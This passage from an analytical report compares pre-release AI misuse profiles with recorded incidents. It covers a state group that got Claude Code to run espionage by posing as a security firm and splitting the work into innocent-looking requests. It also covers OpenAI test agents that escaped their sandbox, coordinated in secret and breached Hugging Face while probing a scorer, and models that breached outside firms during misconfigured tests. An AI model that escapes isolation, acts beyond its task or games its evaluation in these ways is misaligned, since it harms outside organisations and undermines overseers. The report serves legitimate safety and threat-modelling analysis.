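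For now, the hospital should take a complete attack on a simulated network more seriously than a high score on puzzles, and should ask how much its own network differs from the simulated one. In biology, an excellent written protocol is a reason to pay for a laboratory trial, but it isn't a good estimate of how many people could make a virus.

### What forecasters got wrong

A proxy could still be useful if its errors were predictable. If a test usually made the danger look twice as large as it was, and the developer knew this, the developer could halve the result. Learning this requires calibration, which means comparing forecasts with what happened. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

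The laboratory trial provides a rare example. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the virologists' and superforecasters' median forecasts for how many novices would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

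| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, mainly because they expected far too many novices to succeed without a model. But they predicted a smaller relative improvement from the models than the superforecasters did, and their prediction was closer to the actual improvement. A forecaster can badly misjudge how hard a task is and still have a sensible view of how much a model helps, so a useful record should score the two judgements separately.

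In cybersecurity, the error went the other way, and models improved faster than projected. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less surprised by the latest models. It cites a roughly accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so.

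An assessor therefore can't correct for forecasting errors by always lowering or always raising the estimate. A more basic limitation is that these forecasts predict test scores and trial results, not misuse.

### What calibration would need

METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. After several rounds, researchers could see how much people's success in the laboratory usually improves with a given rise in test scores. Finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with about $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. Time is also short, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

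The step from laboratory success to actual harm is much harder to calibrate. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. The forecasters' median was 0.7% if a future trial found that models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. These numbers are useful as a record of the forecasters' beliefs, but 2028 will probably pass without such an outbreak, which would fit all three equally well.

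Ordinary cybercrime happens often enough to test forecasts. Before releasing a model, a developer could write down a prediction such as "a 10% chance that within a year, investigators link this model to at least three ransomware attacks on hospitals". The prediction needs a deadline, a definition of "link" and a named person or body to decide whether it came true. It should also state which safeguards the developer assumed. Otherwise, a developer that forecasts attacks and then prevents them by adding a classifier will look like a poor forecaster.

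Even then, developers would need many forecasts to learn much. Suppose they make 20 separate predictions at 10% each, so that about two should come true. If the real chance is 20% each, four or fewer will still come true about 63% of the time, and even four would not be very surprising if the forecasts were right. One company releasing a few models a year would need a long time to discover that it had been underestimating the danger by half. Companies could learn faster by pooling their forecasts, provided they asked the same questions.

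Checking whether proxy results predict real harm also requires a record of what attackers did. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a widely accessible database that links misuse of models to malicious activity online. Developers can see suspicious requests but often can't see what happened afterwards. People investigating a cyberattack on a hospital can see the damage but may be unable to tell whether a model helped. A database built from company logs would also miss misuse of open models that people run at home, which would make those models look safer than they are.

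## Do real attacks match the profiles written in advance?

Until someone builds such a database, the fullest record of misuse is the reports that AI companies publish about accounts they have banned. A threat profile written before release is based on assumptions about who will misuse the model, what they will use it for and what steps will lead to harm. The recorded cases support some of these assumptions much better than others.

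### An espionage campaign run through a coding tool

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using Claude Code, its ordinary product for programmers, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so perhaps one attempt in seven worked.

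GTG-1002 built a harness that connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools, kept track of each attack and divided the work into small jobs that each looked like a routine technical request. The operators also told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Claude then explored networks, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved each move to a riskier stage. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

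Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Some outside security researchers doubted that figure when Anthropic published it, and objected that the report gave no technical details that others could use to check it, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. An ordinary scanning program sends thousands of requests without human help, so counting requests would make almost any modern attack look automated. The stronger evidence of autonomy is that Claude interpreted what it found and chose its next steps for hours at a time. But Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

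GTG-1002 matches one of the attackers NIST describes, a state that spies on companies and governments, and the steps of its attack were also familiar. But a profile of a human hacker advised by a chatbot would have been wrong, because the AI did much of the work itself. Such a profile would also have been wrong about what the group needed to build, because GTG-1002 used little custom malware and put its effort into the harness.

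A product review of Claude Code could have found this route, since its features include running commands and connecting to outside tools. But the reviewers would have had to consider harm to people who don't use the product.

### Spies, students and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By the end of that period, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. A Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' data and demanded payment. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations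 and took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions.

NIST's guidelines mention states, criminals and hacktivists, so these types of attacker were predictable. Their abilities were less predictable. A profile usually assumes that a lone activist can do much less than a state, but Anthropic says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested this with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explains about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The number of attack techniques an account used was no better a guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored 100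 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

Anthropic designed this score itself, and it measures how worrying a case is rather than how much damage it did. Still, the result is a problem for any profile that uses an actor's skill to estimate how much a model would help them.

Most of the 832 accounts were much less ambitious than GTG-1002. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues admit better detection may explain part of the rise.

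Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, the group described a shift to "industrial-scale" use. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

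The biological cases fit the profiles less well. Anthropic designed its classifier mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, but the five cases it published involve working scientists, some in state programmes, who study dangerous viruses and toxins. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

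A threat profile has to specify a malicious task, but in these cases nobody outside the laboratories knows whether any task was malicious. The same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't distinguish these uses from the text of requests, and wants to offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

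### How soon misuse follows a capability

The dates in Anthropic's reports allow three rough estimates.

| Starting point | Recorded misuse | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use Claude in break-ins but direct it closely (June 2025) | GTG-1002 leaves most of the work to Claude (mid-September 2025) | About three months |
| GTG-1002's campaign (mid-September 2025) | A lone activist manages a team of AI agents (spring 2026) | Six to eight months |
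| Claude Opus 5 comes out (late July 2026) | Someone gets it through an unauthorised reseller to draft a grant application for poxvirus research (by the end of August) | Less than six weeks |

These are the dates when Anthropic noticed the misuse, which may have begun earlier. The poxvirus case shows how quickly people get around Anthropic's restrictions on access, but not how quickly they exploit a new ability, because an older model might have been able to draft the application too.

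Misuse can also come before a test would predict it. No model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated company network by itself until April 2026, seven months after GTG-1002 broke into real organisations, so a developer that waited for that result would have started worrying too late. GTG-1002 had people to check Claude's claims and approve risky steps, and only a few of its 30 targets had to be weak.

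### What the reports miss

Each company sees only part of an operation that uses several companies' models. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. The operators of a research platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic learned about this from code Claude had helped write. Normally it would see only that the requests had stopped, and could conclude that its safeguards had worked.

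Stolen accounts make the record less reliable too. The activist worked for a month using other customers' access keys and mixed the attacks in with those customers' normal traffic.

Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its September report, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so neither sample can show what proportion of attackers use AI. The most skilled attackers may also never have been caught.

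Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This may be because the safeguards worked, few attackers had access, or attackers hid their activity. One case suggests that access mattered. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to reach it.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the models as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on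 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which no human adversary had chosen as a target.

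The attack grew out of tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI never set up this check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

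A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems a fair description of its aim, but METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

METR's account is limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Its approximate count of the agents is probably more trustworthy than its explanation of why they acted as they did.

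A misuse profile written for a human intruder would have matched much of this incident. The agents gained access, increased their privileges, moved between systems and took data, as human attackers do. Their victim was an outside company that held something useful to them. ExploitGym was designed to measure the capability that the agents used.

A profile written in advance would have named the wrong actor and the wrong motive, and these determine which safeguards help. Identity checks and account bans can't stop agents that the developer is running itself. The break-even calculation wouldn't have predicted the attack either, because the agents paid nothing for their attempts and weren't trying to make money. Better isolation would have helped, as would stopping the test when the first alarms went off.

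OpenAI later repeated the tests with the harness and instructions from its products. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A reassuring review of the finished products could therefore have been largely correct and still have missed an attack that began outside any product.

Anthropic also had this problem. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. When a test is set up wrongly, a model told to attack a practice target can attack a real company while still doing its assigned task. The motive in such a case differs from the one at OpenAI, but again there is no human adversary to profile.

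Shah and colleagues would classify the Hugging Face attack as misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. They treat misuse as a separate category. So researchers had foreseen the general danger, but a developer who lists misuse and misalignment threats separately could still overlook an attack in which a misaligned AI system uses the hacking ability from the misuse list.

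### Could anyone have listed these uses?

Attackers' aims change slowly, which is the best reason to think people can list misuses in advance. Spies want secrets, criminals want money and activists want to embarrass their opponents. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions and fitted all of them into ATT&CK, MITRE's existing catalogue of cyberattack techniques. Even the pace of change was partly foreseeable, since Anthropic's tests had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months. Anthropic says it expected further progress but was struck by how quickly that progress appeared in real attacks.

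There were also warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the software service. It fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

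Sceptics can reply that any attack looks predictable once someone finds a category for it. ATT&CK covered every action in Anthropic's data but had no entry for an AI agent that plans and runs a whole attack, the capability that made GTG-1002 so dangerous. "A state uses AI to steal secrets" would have been an accurate prediction in 2024, but a defender wouldn't have known from it to look for thousands of innocent-looking requests from a coding tool.

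Another difficulty is that abilities can combine in many ways. A list of 20 abilities contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. OpenAI had trained its internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are useful abilities for ordinary tasks. They became dangerous when combined with hacking skill, impossible tasks and a shared service. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her, although her job is to study such risks.

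Lists can also omit more familiar threats. NIST's detailed appendices leave out conventional weapons, and Anthropic has since found six cases involving them. In one, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic had foreseen this use in general terms, since it already prohibited weapons development, but it developed new tests for this area only around the time it reported the cases.

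The sceptics are right about detailed scenarios, but they haven't shown that lists of profiles are useless. A profile can be wrong about the actor and still lead a developer to test the right capability, as ExploitGym shows. To guard against hindsight bias, a developer could fix its list before release and have outsiders score each later incident against it, marking the actor, task, use and route to harm separately. This would soon reveal any profile so broad that it matched everything.

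### Exploration, updated lists and shared incidents

One remedy is to let experts explore a model without a fixed list of tasks, as NIST recommends. OpenAI also wants organisations to continually attack their own defences with their own AI agents. This can reveal combinations that nobody thought to write down. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test, so tests have to be isolated well enough to contain agents that look for a way out.

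Anthropic is talking to MITRE about adding AI-run behaviour to ATT&CK, and is developing ways to detect such behaviour. Each update to the list comes after an attack, but it can still help later targets. If a state's methods take six months or more to reach lone activists, as the GTG-1002 dates suggest, defenders have some time to use what they learn from the first case.

Threat modellers can compare real attacks with their profiles only if companies share what they know. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen passwords and keys that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

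METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents. According to The Decoder, it proposes that they find out which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

METR's investigators say in their report that they worried harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But investigators who rely on voluntary access have a reason to be gentle, and legally requiring developers to admit them would reduce this problem.

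The table compares six cases with a misuse profile based on NIST's categories of early 2025.

| Case | Actor | Task or motive | Use of the model | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Matched: a state-sponsored group | Matched: espionage | Partly matched: the model did most of the work itself | Matched: familiar steps, done faster |
| Lone activist | Category matched, but one person did the work of a team | Matched: politics | Partly matched: a team of agents running on stolen access keys | Matched: theft and exposure of personal data |
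| Virus and toxin researchers | Partly matched: trained scientists, some in state programmes | Unknown: no evidence of intent to harm | Matched: planning, analysis and writing | No harm recorded |
| Rocket developers in Yemen | Outside the detailed appendices | Outside the detailed appendices: conventional weapons | Claude took the place of software engineers | A field test that apparently failed |
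| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Not matched: agents under test | Not matched: passing the test | Capability matched, but no user asked for the attack | Matched: an intrusion into an outside company |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Not matched: models under test | Not matched: no human adversary | Capability matched, but in a test rather than in misuse | Matched: breaches of three outside organisations |
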